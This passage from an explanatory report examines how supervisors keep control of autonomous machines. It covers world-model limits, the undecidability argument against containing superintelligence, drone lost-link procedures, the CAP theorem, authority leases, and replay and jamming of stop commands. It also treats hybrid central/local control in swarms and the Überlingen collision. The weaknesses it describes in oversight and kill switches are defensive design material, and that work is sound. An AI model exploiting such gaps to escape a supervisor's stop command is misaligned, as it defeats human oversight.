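A capable system may also make errors in the model more dangerous. A cautious driver seldom brakes as late as the stopping rule permits, so a wrong value for the brakes may go unnoticed for years. A program rewarded for arriving early would brake that late at every opportunity and so depend on that value. More generally, a system that searches through many plans for the best score is likely to pick some that score well only because the model is wrong.

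Supporters of the approach reasonably reply that a world model does not have to describe everything, as long as it sets correct bounds on what matters for one task. The braking rule leaves out the weather, the driver and the cargo, but it is still useful if the value for the brakes is low enough. The system can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand over to a simple backup controller when they diverge, as in runtime assurance. This requires a safe backup and a warning that comes early enough. A power network might offer both. It is much harder to identify a safe backup for an AI system that has already given a million people bad advice. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether engineers can find tasks narrow enough to model but valuable enough to justify the effort.

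Another objection is that verified guarantees of safety are mathematically impossible. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) argues that no program can decide in every case whether another program will harm people. Suppose such a program existed. For any harmless program T, we could write a new program that runs T and then does something harmful. The new program would cause harm exactly when T finishes, so checking it for harm would reveal whether T finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine in every case whether another program finishes.

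The argument is sound, but it concerns a detector that must answer correctly for every possible program. A safety checker can instead answer "not proved" and refuse permission. The van's monitor does this by rejecting any command it cannot show to be safe, including some that would have turned out well. Designers can also restrict what they submit to the checker. If a program may run for only a thousand steps, for example, the checker can run it for that long in isolation to see whether it finishes. The result of Alfonseca and colleagues means that a checker that never approves a dangerous program must reject some harmless ones, but it does not show how many, which is what matters in practice.

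Progress since the proposal has been fastest in producing proofs. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs that the code met the specifications. The success rate was 27% in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny, three systems for writing and checking such proofs. On a separate test of proofs in Dafny, the best score had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. These systems check each proof automatically, so engineers have to trust the checking software but not the language model that wrote the proof. However, the models did not have to write the specifications, and the proofs covered the code's behaviour, not its effects on the world.

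World models have improved more slowly, and mostly for closed systems. Adalat and colleagues' 2026 contracts between shielded agents hold in simulated settings whose rules the researchers knew completely. The F-16 safety filter worked on a real aircraft, but its model did not predict the small overshoot in load.

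## Can a supervisor stop a machine it cannot reach?

A machine can enforce an on-board limit without a radio link, but a stop command works only if it arrives. Suppose a control room orders a delivery van to stop and repeats the order every second. If the network loses 5% of messages independently, the chance that the first three orders all fail is 1 in 8,000. If a tunnel blocks the signal for two minutes, all 120 orders sent in that time fail. When the control room receives no reply, it can't tell whether the van is still driving or has stopped and the network lost its reply.

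People therefore have to choose in advance how a machine will behave when its link fails. This choice is part of oversight because it is the supervisor's only control until the link comes back.

### Stopping, continuing, returning or holding position

| Behaviour | Road vehicle | Aircraft | Uncrewed submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Easy, but it may block a lane or a railway crossing | Impossible in the air for a fixed-wing aircraft, which has to land first | With the motor off, the craft drifts and slowly rises or sinks |
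| Continue | Keeps traffic moving, but nobody can call the vehicle back | Easy for air traffic controllers to predict | Normal, because the craft is out of contact for most of a mission |
| Return | Needs a drivable route through the same traffic | Needs enough fuel and a path clear of hills and other aircraft | Needs enough battery and a good estimate of position |
| Hold position | The same as stopping | Circling or hovering until fuel or battery runs low | Uses power to resist the current |

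A spacecraft in safe mode can wait for days, but a stopped car may be in danger within seconds, as when robotaxis stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads in Wuhan. Pulling off the road first is usually safer, but it requires working sensors, so a car that has lost both its link and its view of the road may have to stop where it is.

Losing contact is a much weaker sign of trouble under water, because seawater absorbs most radio signals within metres and sound takes ten seconds to travel 15 km. A submarine that aborted its mission whenever it lost contact would rarely finish one. Its operators can instead program it to abort when it misses a scheduled contact. For example, it might surface at noon, listen for an hour and head for a recovery point if nobody answers. Surfacing restores radio contact and satellite navigation, but it is dangerous in a shipping lane and may be impossible under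 ice.

Operators can also combine these behaviours. A small drone might hover for a minute in case the link returns, then fly home, and land early if its battery runs low.

### Lost-link procedures for drones

Large drones that share the sky with airliners need a lost-link procedure that other people can predict, starting with a rule for when the link counts as lost. SLCAA's *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2024), Sierra Leone's version of the international rules, treats a link as interrupted if it is temporarily unavailable, intermittent, too slow or likely to corrupt messages. If the problem lasts longer than a set decision time, the link counts as lost.

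*Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, by Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, reports a proposal from a 2020 working paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. The working paper suggested that a drone that loses its control link should wait before starting its lost-link procedure, for 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport and for four minutes elsewhere. A cargo drone cruising at 160 knots covers almost 20 km in four minutes. A shorter wait would reduce that distance but would trigger the procedure more often during brief interruptions.

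Once the decision time has passed, the drone changes its transponder code to 7400, which identifies it on controllers' screens as a drone without a pilot link. It usually stays on its route for a set period so that controllers can move other aircraft out of the way. The next part of its procedure may be to continue to its destination, divert to another airport or circle at an agreed point. If the link comes back, the pilot and controllers must still agree how the drone will rejoin its normal flight plan.

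The FAA's *Chapter 5. Radar* sets out the US rules for controllers. The operator programs the lost-link procedure into the drone's flight management system together with its flight plan. A controller who sees code 7400 looks up the procedure in the drone's certificate and coordinates with others so that the drone can carry it out. If the drone departs from the procedure, the controller follows the rules for emergencies. Britain began using the same code on 7 May 2026, although Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400* noted that ICAO had not yet adopted it.

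A drone that loses its control link can follow a predictable route and still fly too close to other aircraft. Sakakeeny and colleagues simulated 99 drone flights into Fort Worth Alliance Airport in Texas, among about 4,700 real flights recorded on one day in January 2022. They counted an aircraft as too close if it came within three nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of a drone. The standard lost-link procedure sent drones from Shreveport straight over Dallas-Fort Worth International, one of the world's busiest airports, and the median flight came too close to six aircraft. The median was five for drones that continued on their flight plan and three for drones that detoured around the busy airspace. On the other three routes, the standard procedure gave a median of three.

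Because the recorded aircraft could not react, the counts estimate the number of aircraft that controllers or pilots would have had to move, not the number of near-collisions. The counts varied widely even on the same route, and all the flights arrived at one airport during one morning. The detour is still a good reason to plan lost-link routes for each airport separately, because a general rule about where to go next can send an aircraft through the worst airspace.

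If a drone strays, a military aircraft can try to intercept it, but that may not stop it either. *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (Diotalevi, 2026), written from the perspective of air traffic controllers, explains that the present rules rely heavily on visual signals between the two aircraft, and a drone has no pilot on board to see them. Its collision-avoidance system also keeps working after the link is lost, so it may manoeuvre away from the interceptor. An ICAO panel has approved a warning to interceptors about this.

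### What the CAP theorem rules out

Better radios can make partitions rarer, but no software can remove the choice that a partition forces. The CAP theorem, named after consistency, availability and partition tolerance, states this limit for shared data. Eric Brewer proposed it in 2000, and Gilbert and Lynch proved it in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (2002).

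Gilbert and Lynch consider a value that several computers can read and change. Atomic consistency means that the operations look as if a single computer had carried them out one at a time, so a read that begins after a change is complete must return the new value or a later one. Availability means that every request to a working computer eventually gets a response. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee both properties in every run if the network has no clocks and can lose messages.

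To prove this, suppose the shared value is the van's current order, and the control room changes it from "drive" to "stop" during a partition. The van then looks up its order. It has received the same messages as if the control room had changed nothing, so any answer the lookup returns must be "drive". If the lookup waits for confirmation instead, it may never return an answer.

During a partition, then, units cannot always keep acting and also always follow the latest central decision. The theorem is about data, though, and does not show that stopping is safe or even obedient. If the van stops whenever it loses contact, it may stop when the control room still wants it to drive. If it keeps driving, it may miss an order to stop. The designers can choose which of these errors the van makes, but they cannot rule out both.

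Gilbert and Lynch's definition of availability also has no time limit, so a response after an hour would count. A van in traffic needs one within a fraction of a second. *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (2021) therefore replaces the partition with a measure of delay, and proves that if the delay grows without limit, inconsistency or unavailability must too. Its central coordination scheme keeps inconsistency below a chosen limit, but a partition makes the wait unlimited. *Consistency vs. Availability in Distributed Real-Time Systems* (2023) extends consistency to the physical world, where a computer's record of a gap in traffic may no longer match the road.

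*A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) questions whether the theorem is much use for practical trade-offs, and proposes studying how much each operation slows down as network delay increases. This is useful for examining a fleet, because network delay should not affect how quickly a vehicle brakes for an obstacle, whereas a vehicle that needs an operator's approval to cross a solid line has to wait for the full network round trip and the operator's response.

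Clocks help a computer detect lost messages. Suppose every message either arrives within a known time t₁ or never arrives, and the receiver processes it within a known time t₂. Gilbert and Lynch show that if a computer waits 2t₁ + t₂ without a reply, it can conclude that a message was lost. With t₁ = 0.5 seconds and t₂ = 0.1 seconds, the wait is 1.1 seconds. The system can then be consistent whenever all messages arrive and use old data only when some are lost. It can also guarantee that old orders disappear within a fixed time after the network recovers. But during a long partition, a van could still spend hours following an old order to drive.

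### How an authority lease works

An authority lease sets a time limit on such an order. It is permission to act that expires unless the supervisor renews it. For the van, it could work as follows:

1. The control room gives the van permission to drive for three seconds, and records when that permission ends.
2. Every second, it sends a renewal that extends the permission to three seconds from the time of sending.
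3. The van resets its timer whenever a valid renewal arrives.
4. To withdraw permission, the control room sends a stop command and also stops sending renewals.
5. If the stop command fails to arrive, the van's timer runs out and the van starts its fallback behaviour.
6. The control room waits until the lease must have expired, plus a margin, before it relies on the van having begun to stop.

The van has to count from when a renewal is sent. If it counted from arrival, a renewal delayed ten seconds by a congested network would let it drive ten seconds too long. *T-Lease* (2021), a lease design meant to withstand attackers, requires that the granter's record show the holder as having the lease for as long as the lease is unexpired by the holder's own timer. A slow clock in the van could break this condition, so the control room needs a margin.

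Leases would also solve a problem at the one-lane tunnel, where nobody could safely replace a lost token without knowing that the old one was gone. If the token expires, the supervisor knows when its holder can no longer enter. But the holder may already be inside, so the supervisor also has to allow time for it to leave or check that the tunnel is empty.

The right length for a lease depends on how often it would lapse by mistake. Suppose the network loses each renewal with probability p, independently of the others, and the lease expires after n misses in a row. A run of losses begins after a message that arrives, so the expected number of false lapses per day is

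86,400·(1 − p)·pⁿ

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. With p = 0.05 and n = 3, the result is about 10 a day. With n = 6 it is 0.0013 a day, or about one in two years. For a fleet of forty vans, that is a false lapse every three and a half minutes with the shorter lease and one every three weeks with the longer one.

With the longer lease, the van may keep driving for up to three seconds longer after the control room has withdrawn permission. At 15 m/s, that is up to another 45 metres before it begins to stop.

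### When the losses are connected

Real losses often come in runs. Suppose the network still loses 5% of renewals on average, but each loss has an 80% chance of being followed by another. The average run then lasts five seconds, and the lease lapses far more often.

| Misses before the lease expires | False lapses with independent losses | False lapses with runs of losses | Furthest a van drives after its last renewal, at 15 m/s |
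|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 a day | 550 a day | 45 m |
| 6 | One in two years | 280 a day | 90 m |
| 61 | Practically never | One in two years | 915 m |

The company would need a lease of about a minute to get back to one false lapse in two years, and a van without permission could drive almost a kilometre in that time. The company should measure how long the gaps last on its actual routes before setting the lease length.

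The whole fleet can also lose contact at once. If the control room's server takes ten seconds to restart, none of the forty vans receives a renewal, so every six-second lease expires and all forty vans stop.

The most useful protection is a good local fallback, such as driving to the nearest safe parking place using only the van's own sensors and a stored map. A van with this fallback can move for longer without supervision, so the company has to decide beforehand which streets it may use.

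Staggered expiry limits how many vans stop at once. If the company spread the forty leases evenly between 30 and 150 seconds, a one-minute outage would stop about ten vans. An outage of two and a half minutes would stop all forty, but one every three seconds, which gives traffic time to adjust. But the van with the longest lease could drive for two and a half minutes after the company had withdrawn permission. Vans that carry dangerous loads should therefore get the short leases.

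A second channel can reduce false lapses without making the lease longer. If two channels each lose 5% of messages independently, both fail 0.25% of the time. Three double misses in a row are then as likely as six misses in a row on one channel, so a three-second lease lapses by mistake only about once in two years. But two mobile networks may share a mast or a power supply and fail together, and extra channels don't help if the server that sends the renewals has crashed. The second channel therefore also needs its own sender, and both senders must stop when the supervisor withdraws permission.

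### Who else could stop the fleet?

A command that can stop every machine is dangerous if somebody sends it by mistake or an attacker sends it. A false stop can strand ambulances behind stopped vans or leave cars standing on a fast road. The fleet therefore needs protection against false commands as well as lost ones.

Authentication lets a van check who sent a command. The control room uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the message, and the van checks the code before it obeys. An attacker without the key cannot make a valid code, but could record a real message and send it again. A replayed stop command would halt the van, while a replayed renewal might keep it driving after the control room had withdrawn permission. Numbering the messages and including an expiry time prevents both. According to a conference document from the ITU, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies,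 ICAO's security requirements for drone links cover authentication, message integrity and protection against replay.

These checks usually take milliseconds, so they add little delay. A bigger problem is that they can reject a real command. A van that missed the last change of keys will reject commands from its own control room. A lease covers this case because the van will also reject renewals, so its permission will run out.

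Authentication cannot protect against jamming. If vans stop whenever they receive no renewals, anyone with a strong enough transmitter can stop them without knowing a key. If they keep driving without renewals, the same transmitter can prevent the control room from stopping them. Similarly, the safety property in *T-Lease* is meant to hold even when an attacker is present, but its guarantee that a holder can obtain a lease applies only when there is no attacker.

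A key also doesn't help if an authorised employee sends the wrong command. The company can require approval from more than one person, but that rule also applies in real emergencies. Suppose each employee has a 95% chance of responding to a real emergency within 20 seconds and a 1% chance of approving a stop after a false alarm.

| Approval needed | Genuine stop approved within 20 seconds | False alarm leads to a stop |
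|---|---|---|
| One person on duty | 95% | 1% |
| Both of two people | 90% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three people | 99.3% | 0.03% |

The two-of-three rule does better than a single person on both counts, but only if the three judge independently. If a faulty display shows them all the same imaginary crash, they could easily all believe it. The third person also has to be on duty at all times.

Even if a second approval takes only 20 seconds, each van still travels another 300 metres at 15 m/s. The delay hardly matters if the company is clearing the streets before a storm, but it could be fatal if a software update has just disabled the brakes. One sensible compromise is to let any operator stop a single van immediately but require two people to stop the fleet.

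The company could also send a fleet-wide stop order to ten vans at a time, 30 seconds apart. If the first group stopped in dangerous places, the staff could cancel the order for the rest. But the last ten vans would receive the order 90 seconds after the first ten, so the company would need a faster command for faults that make every van dangerous.

Restarting the fleet needs its own rule. If one person can restart it, an attacker with one employee's stolen login could send the vans back onto the road after a justified stop. Requiring two people makes a mistaken stop last longer, and some of the vans may be blocking a road.

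## How do hybrid designs divide authority between the centre and the machine?

A van that drives under an authority lease and follows its own fallback when the lease runs out combines central and local control. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, doubted that such combinations could work in the systems that need them most. He developed his argument, known as normal accident theory, from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant.

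The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* explains the theory through two properties. A system is complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw. It is tightly coupled if its processes are fast, run in a fixed order and leave little slack, so that a failure in one part soon spreads to others. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex, a university is complex but loosely coupled, and a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, the operators could easily have handled each of four failures separately, but the failures happened together and produced misleading readings. The operators then made the situation worse by responding as their training required.

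When a system is tightly coupled, decisions need to be central because events move fast and only the top of the organisation has a complete view. If the system is also complex, decisions need to be local as well, because only the people next to the equipment can make sense of a strange combination of small failures. According to the entry, it is "difficult, and perhaps impossible" for a system to be centralised and decentralised at the same time. This judgement is based on case studies and falls short of a claim that the combination is impossible. Loosening the coupling is one way out, according to the entry. Separation rules and narrow routes did this to some extent for air traffic.

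### Crews that changed who was in charge

The main reply to Perrow came from researchers who studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a short, moving deck. A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, and Rochlin and colleagues expected constant formal orders. They were surprised by how flexibly the crew worked from day to day.

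In 1991 Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, of the same research group, described how authority shifted with the pace of work. In quiet periods, orders followed rank. When work sped up, the people with the relevant skill made the decisions, whatever their rank, and in an emergency everyone moved into roles they had rehearsed. A junior sailor who sees a hazard on the deck can call off a landing without asking an officer. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this research, also refers to separate authority structures for normal, high-tempo and emergency times, in organisations that were nearly error-free at their best.

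If authority can move, an organisation does not have to be centralised and decentralised at the same moment. The evidence for this reply is limited, though, because the researchers studied particular units within larger organisations, which may not represent the whole, and chose them for their good records. To show that shifting authority prevented accidents, they would also have had to look for organisations that shifted authority and had accidents anyway. *Accidents, Normal* similarly criticises accident investigators for rarely examining plants that had the same faults but no accident.

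The political scientist Scott Sagan compared both theories with accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces, and *Accidents, Normal* reports that he found the high-reliability view inadequate. But Perrow's theory is hard to refute, since a long safe record may only mean that the accident has not happened yet. The carrier studies do show that people who have trained together to hand authority back and forth can do so many times a day. A machine, however, switches only when a condition in its program is met.

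### Limits from the centre, choices on the spot

Engineers have several ways of writing such conditions. The table compares four.

| Design | Who sets the limits | Who acts | What triggers a change | What happens if the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central envelope | The company or commander, in advance | The unit | A situation outside the envelope, or new limits from the centre | The unit keeps to its last envelope |
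| Adjustable autonomy | The centre, including a time limit for answers | A person who answers in time, otherwise the unit | The unit's request, then a timer | The timer runs out and the unit acts |
| Self-forming hierarchy | Programmers, before the mission | Each robot, guided by a temporary leader | Robots meet, separate or compete to lead | Robots that are cut off form a new group |
| Switching control | Programmers, who choose a threshold | Single robots, or a group under a leader | The number of events nearby | Kelly and colleagues did not test this |

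The central envelope is the simplest design, and Perseverance drives under one between waypoints. Armies have long used a human version called mission command, in which a commander states the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. The Prussians developed the idea after Napoleon defeated them, and many modern forces have adopted it, according to Mark McCallum's *Autonomous Systems, Auftragstaktik, and Governance* (2019), an opinion piece in The Forge, an online publication of Australia's Department of Defence.

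Mission command depends on trust, which Australian doctrine says commanders can build only through intensive, realistic training. McCallum argues that forces should build trust in machines through the checks they already apply to people and aircraft. A machine would need a qualification for each type of mission, and regular retests if it keeps learning in service. Someone would also have to approve the data used to train and test it. McCallum reports no trial of this proposal.

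The comparison with soldiers fails when orders no longer serve their purpose. If a commander orders a platoon to hold a bridge so that refugees can cross, and the refugees take a different road, a good lieutenant would realise that the bridge no longer matters. A machine instructed to "stay within 200 metres of the bridge" would stay there unless its designers had found a way to represent the purpose as well as the limit. For most current machines, mission command therefore amounts to an operating envelope.

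An envelope can be too strict, as AutoNav's slope limits were in 2024, or too loose, as the van's was when it let the van drive over the fire hose. People can correct either error while the link works, but if it fails, the unit keeps an envelope that may be out of date. The centre should therefore attach an expiry time to any limit that depends on changing facts, such as a list of closed roads.

### How long should a machine wait for an answer?

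Under adjustable autonomy, a unit asks for help but acts by itself if no answer comes. Waymo describes its cars as working in roughly this way. In the early 2000s, Paul Scerri, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe developed such plans for software assistants that rearranged office meetings when their owners did not respond.

A simple model shows when a time limit makes sense. Let c be the cost of each second of waiting. Let H be the expected harm from acting alone, which is the probability of a mistake that a supervisor would have prevented, multiplied by the loss it would cause. If answers arrive at random at an average rate of μ per second, another second of waiting costs c and has a chance μ of avoiding H. Waiting is worthwhile if

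μ·H > c

Because none of these quantities changes during the wait, the unit should either act at once or wait for as long as it takes, rather than act after a set time limit.

A time limit becomes useful once silence counts as evidence that the link is dead. If f is the probability at the start that no answer will ever come, the best limit is

T = (1/μ)·ln[((1 − f)/f)·(μH/c − 1)]

If the result is negative, or if μH is no greater than c, the unit should act immediately. For example, if answers take 50 seconds on average when the link works (μ = 0.02) and H is 100 times the cost of one second of waiting, the best limit is 110 seconds when f is 10% and 69 seconds when f is 20%. If a mistake would do five times as much harm, the limit at 10% rises to 220 seconds. The formula assumes that a dead link stays dead, that the supervisor's answer is right and that the cost of each second of waiting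 is constant. If that cost rose over time, a limit could be justified even on a perfect link.

What the unit does when the time runs out probably matters more than the exact limit. It could carry out the action it asked about, treating silence as consent, or it could do something it already has permission to do, such as return to a parking place. If silence counts as consent, a jammer or an overloaded control room can turn every request into a permission. Retreating avoids this problem but leaves the task undone.

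People can also change the level of autonomy themselves. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), volunteers moved a swarm of robots with the help of another robot, somewhat as a shepherd uses a dog. They reported a lower workload when they could call up ready-made manoeuvres than when they steered directly. Some suggested normally using the manoeuvres but taking direct control if the swarm split or scattered. The swarm did split in trials where the robots were programmed to stay together only loosely, but the experiment did not test this combined approach.

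### Robots that choose and replace their leaders

A fixed leader is a weak point, because the whole group depends on it. Zhu, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Self-organizing nervous systems for robot swarms*, developed a hierarchy that robots build and repair by themselves, using messages only between robots that are near each other. It works as follows:

1. Each robot starts as the leader, or "brain", of a group of one.
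2. When two robots from different groups meet, each tries to recruit the other. They compare quality scores for their groups, and the robot from the lower-scoring group joins the other, bringing its own followers with it.
3. Each robot sends sensor information up to its parent, the robot directly above it, and receives instructions from it.
4. A robot weighs those instructions against local needs, such as an obstacle in front of it.
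5. A robot that loses its parent becomes a brain again and keeps the robots below it.

The researchers tested this with drones and small wheeled robots on four missions, such as crossing a field of obstacles or finding a missing robot. They ran each mission at least five times with eight real robots and at least 50 times in simulation with up to 65. The robots completed every trial. One mission required them to pass through the widest opening in a wall. A robot that detected both sides of an opening left its parent and raised its own score according to the opening's width, so the swarm regrouped around the robot that first found the widest opening. Authority therefore moved to the best-informed robot, much as it moved to the best-informed people on the carriers at busy times.

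Zhu and colleagues also tested robot failures. When they shut down a brain, another robot replaced it automatically. In five trials with eight real robots, they permanently disabled several, and the rest carried on as long as at least one robot of each type still worked. But when a drone failed, some of the wheeled robots below it lost contact with the main group, because wheeled robots have no useful view of their own and rely on the drones' cameras. In 50 simulated trials, all communication among 65 robots failed for 30 seconds. The main group re-formed every time and left at most three robots behind.

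The method becomes less reliable as the swarm grows. In simulations, every trial with up to 125 robots formed a single stable group in the time allowed, but about 5% of trials with 125 to 220 robots failed to do so, as did about 20% with 220 to 250. Position errors also build up because each robot follows another that is itself slightly out of place. The abstract's claim that the method keeps the scalability and fault tolerance of ordinary swarms is therefore fair for about a hundred robots, but less so for several hundred.

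A more serious gap for oversight is that the trials covered only robots that shut down and whole swarms that lost their vision or radio for a time. No trial tested a brain that kept working but gave wrong orders, and replacing silent brains does not protect the group from that failure. The quality score is random unless the designers define it for the mission, so a robot that wins the contest is not necessarily fit to lead. An investigator would also need a record of which robot was the brain at each moment, because the role might pass between robots several times in one mission.

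### Switching between central and local control

*Trade-offs of Dynamic Control Structure in Human-swarm Systems* (Kelly, Soorati and colleagues, 2024) simulated robots that switched control structure according to how much was happening around them. Twenty-five robots monitored an area 100 metres square, in which events appeared at random, mostly near the middle. One robot had to watch an event for 200 seconds to complete it, and several together needed proportionally less time.

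In the local version, each robot wandered until it found an event, then went to watch it. In the hierarchical version, a robot that detected enough events stopped and became the root of a tree, and passing robots joined it. Once a minute the root moved its least useful outer member to a better place. The hybrid version raised the threshold for becoming a root to three events, and robots that detected fewer behaved as in the local version.

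| Version | Median wait before a robot observed an event | Messages to the operator per second |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 42.1 seconds | 9.9 |
| Hierarchical | 34.0 seconds | 4.5 |
| Hybrid | 26.4 seconds | 3.9 |

The hybrid did best because it was slower to centralise. Robots in the hierarchical version formed trees as soon as they met a few events, often away from the busy middle, and then took a long time to move. With a very high threshold, the hybrid behaved like the local version and lost the benefit of coordination. Much of that benefit came from the decisions the root made once a minute. Without these decisions, the median wait rose to 45.9 seconds, slightly longer than with no trees.

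According to the abstract, the hybrid beat a centralised system by 19.2%, but in the results that figure is the hierarchical version's gain over the local one. The hybrid's gain over the hierarchical version was 22%. The abstract also gives a 23.1% reduction in messages, whereas the medians imply a reduction of about 13% compared with the hierarchical version and 61% with the local one. None of the versions had a single central controller, since even the hierarchical one could form several trees, each with its own root.

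Kelly and colleagues used the number of messages as a stand-in for an operator's workload, and did not test with a human operator or with limits on communication. Kelly then studied a hybrid swarm with limited communication in a 2025 doctoral thesis, *Self-organised communication-aware control structures for robot swarms*, and again found that more centralisation did not guarantee better performance. The thesis also looks at whether a swarm could learn during a mission how centralised to be. Designers might then not have to choose a threshold in advance, but a supervisor would find it harder to predict who will be in charge.

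### Two opposite orders over Überlingen

In all these designs, the centre and the machine can give different instructions. On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany after this happened. All 71 people on board died, 69 in a Tupolev airliner and two in a Boeing cargo aircraft.

Both aircraft had TCAS, an onboard collision-avoidance system. It exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and calculates the time until they are closest. At cruising height, it alerts the pilots to traffic when that time falls below 48 seconds. Below 35 seconds, it issues an instruction to climb or descend, and the two aircraft's systems coordinate so that their instructions are in opposite directions. This decentralised arrangement needs no controller.

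The controller in Zurich was working alone, and a late flight meant he had to cover two screens about three metres apart. Maintenance had disabled his radar's visual collision alert and his main telephone line. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the danger and rang three times without getting through. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reconstructs the last 50 seconds before the collision.

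| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic | |
| 21:34:49 | | | Tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS says climb, but the crew descend | TCAS says descend, and the crew descend | |
| 21:35:03 | | | Repeats the order to descend |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS says descend faster | |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew report their TCAS descent | Busy at the other screen |
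| 21:35:24 | TCAS says climb faster | | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. The copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and was told that the controller was guiding them down. The controller did not know what the TCAS on either aircraft had advised. He also told the crew that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was coming from the left.

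The aircraft collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the Boeing crew followed TCAS. They would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed the same source of instructions, whichever it was. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, as the controller expected, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If the Tupolev had climbed as TCAS advised, the aircraft would have moved apart from the start.

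*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident bureau (BFU), names two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew continued to descend against the TCAS instruction. It also identifies causes in the wider system. The international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Swiss air navigation company had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested.

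The manuals also conflicted, and each crew followed the procedures it had learned. According to the FAA, the Tupolev's flight manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. The Boeing operator's manual clearly instructed pilots to follow TCAS. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, which a pilot could read as giving the controller priority.

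The investigators concluded that the TCAS instruction must have the highest priority, because the system issues one only when the other protections have failed. By then, pilots have no time to check with a controller. At Überlingen, 36 seconds passed between the first TCAS instruction and the collision, and the Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report what they were doing. Under ICAO's procedures, pilots must now follow TCAS even if a controller says the opposite. Once a pilot has reported such a manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, gives TCAS precedence over everything except basic dangers such as hitting the ground.

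Telling the pilots to choose the safer of the two instructions would not have helped, since neither climbing nor descending was safer in itself. Both crews needed to use the same rule, and nobody could have arranged that in the last half-minute.

It makes sense for TCAS to have priority over the controller because it measures the relevant facts directly and has more recent data. That reason does not apply to disagreements about how to interpret a scene, such as whether a stopped school bus is picking up children, so a company needs to set the order of precedence separately for each type of decision.

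### The blocked road with a complete hybrid

The delivery van behind the removal lorry can now have a full set of rules. The company gives it an envelope. It may cross the solid line by itself at up to 10 km/h if all of these hold:

- its sensors show 100 metres of clear road
- the street has a speed limit of 30 km/h or less
- it detects no emergency vehicle and no unidentified object in the open lane
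- its list of streets closed by the fire service is less than ten minutes old

If all the conditions are met, the van passes the lorry and logs what it did. If 70 of every 100 blocked roads meet them, the control room receives 30 requests instead of 100.

On this occasion something flat is lying in the open lane, and the van cannot identify it.

1. The van stops behind the lorry and sends a numbered request, with pictures and the condition that failed.
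2. After 56 seconds, an answer arrives. The operator has recognised a flattened cardboard box and approves the crossing.
3. The approval covers this one manoeuvre and expires after 20 seconds, because a cyclist or a fire engine may arrive in the meantime.
4. The van waits for a clear gap and crosses, while its runtime assurance monitor can still brake if somebody steps out.
5. If no answer has come after 90 seconds, the van closes the request and reverses to the nearest safe parking place.
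6. If an answer arrives after that, the van rejects it, because its number belongs to a closed request.

The operator interprets the object, while the van controls the timing. If time runs out before the operator answers, the van retreats instead of crossing, so it never treats silence as consent. If a car has pulled up behind it, the van cannot retreat and has to stay where it is with its hazard lights on, leaving the street blocked.

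The company also has to decide which instruction the van follows when instructions conflict. The van's collision monitor has the highest priority, followed by a stop order from the control room, an operator's answer and the van's own plan. The stop order needs an exception for when the van is in the oncoming lane. The van should then return to its own lane before stopping, so that it doesn't stop in front of traffic. An authority lease, with the same exception, covers stop orders that don't arrive.

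The log should let an investigator work out who had authority at every moment. It should record the version of the envelope in force, whether each condition was met, when the van and the control room sent and received each message, and which pictures the operator saw and how old they were. The van should store its own copy until the link returns, because a log kept only in the control room would have gaps for the periods when the van acted alone.

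### What can later review find?

Review replaces some of the approval that the operators no longer give, but it finds rare errors slowly. If one local crossing in 200 is wrong, the chance of finding at least one wrong crossing among n randomly chosen cases is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

For 100 cases this is 39%, and it takes about 600 to reach 95%. If the forty vans make 70 local crossings a day and the staff review one in ten, 600 reviews take almost three months. The company can speed this up by always reviewing crossings with hard braking, a complaint or a condition that was only just met. It still needs the random sample, because a van will not brake for a hose it has not detected.

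If a reviewer does find the hose, the company could require a fresh list of fire closures, as in the envelope above. That would have prevented the error, but it also makes a local decision depend on central data. If the link fails for more than ten minutes, the list expires, all forty vans lose the right to pass obstacles by themselves, and none of them can reach an operator to ask. The company would be replacing an occasional error with a failure that affects every van at once. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the link fails for that long, which the company can check in its logs. Trying a new envelope on four vans before the other thirty-six would at least limit the effect of a bad change.

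### Faults that the hybrid adds

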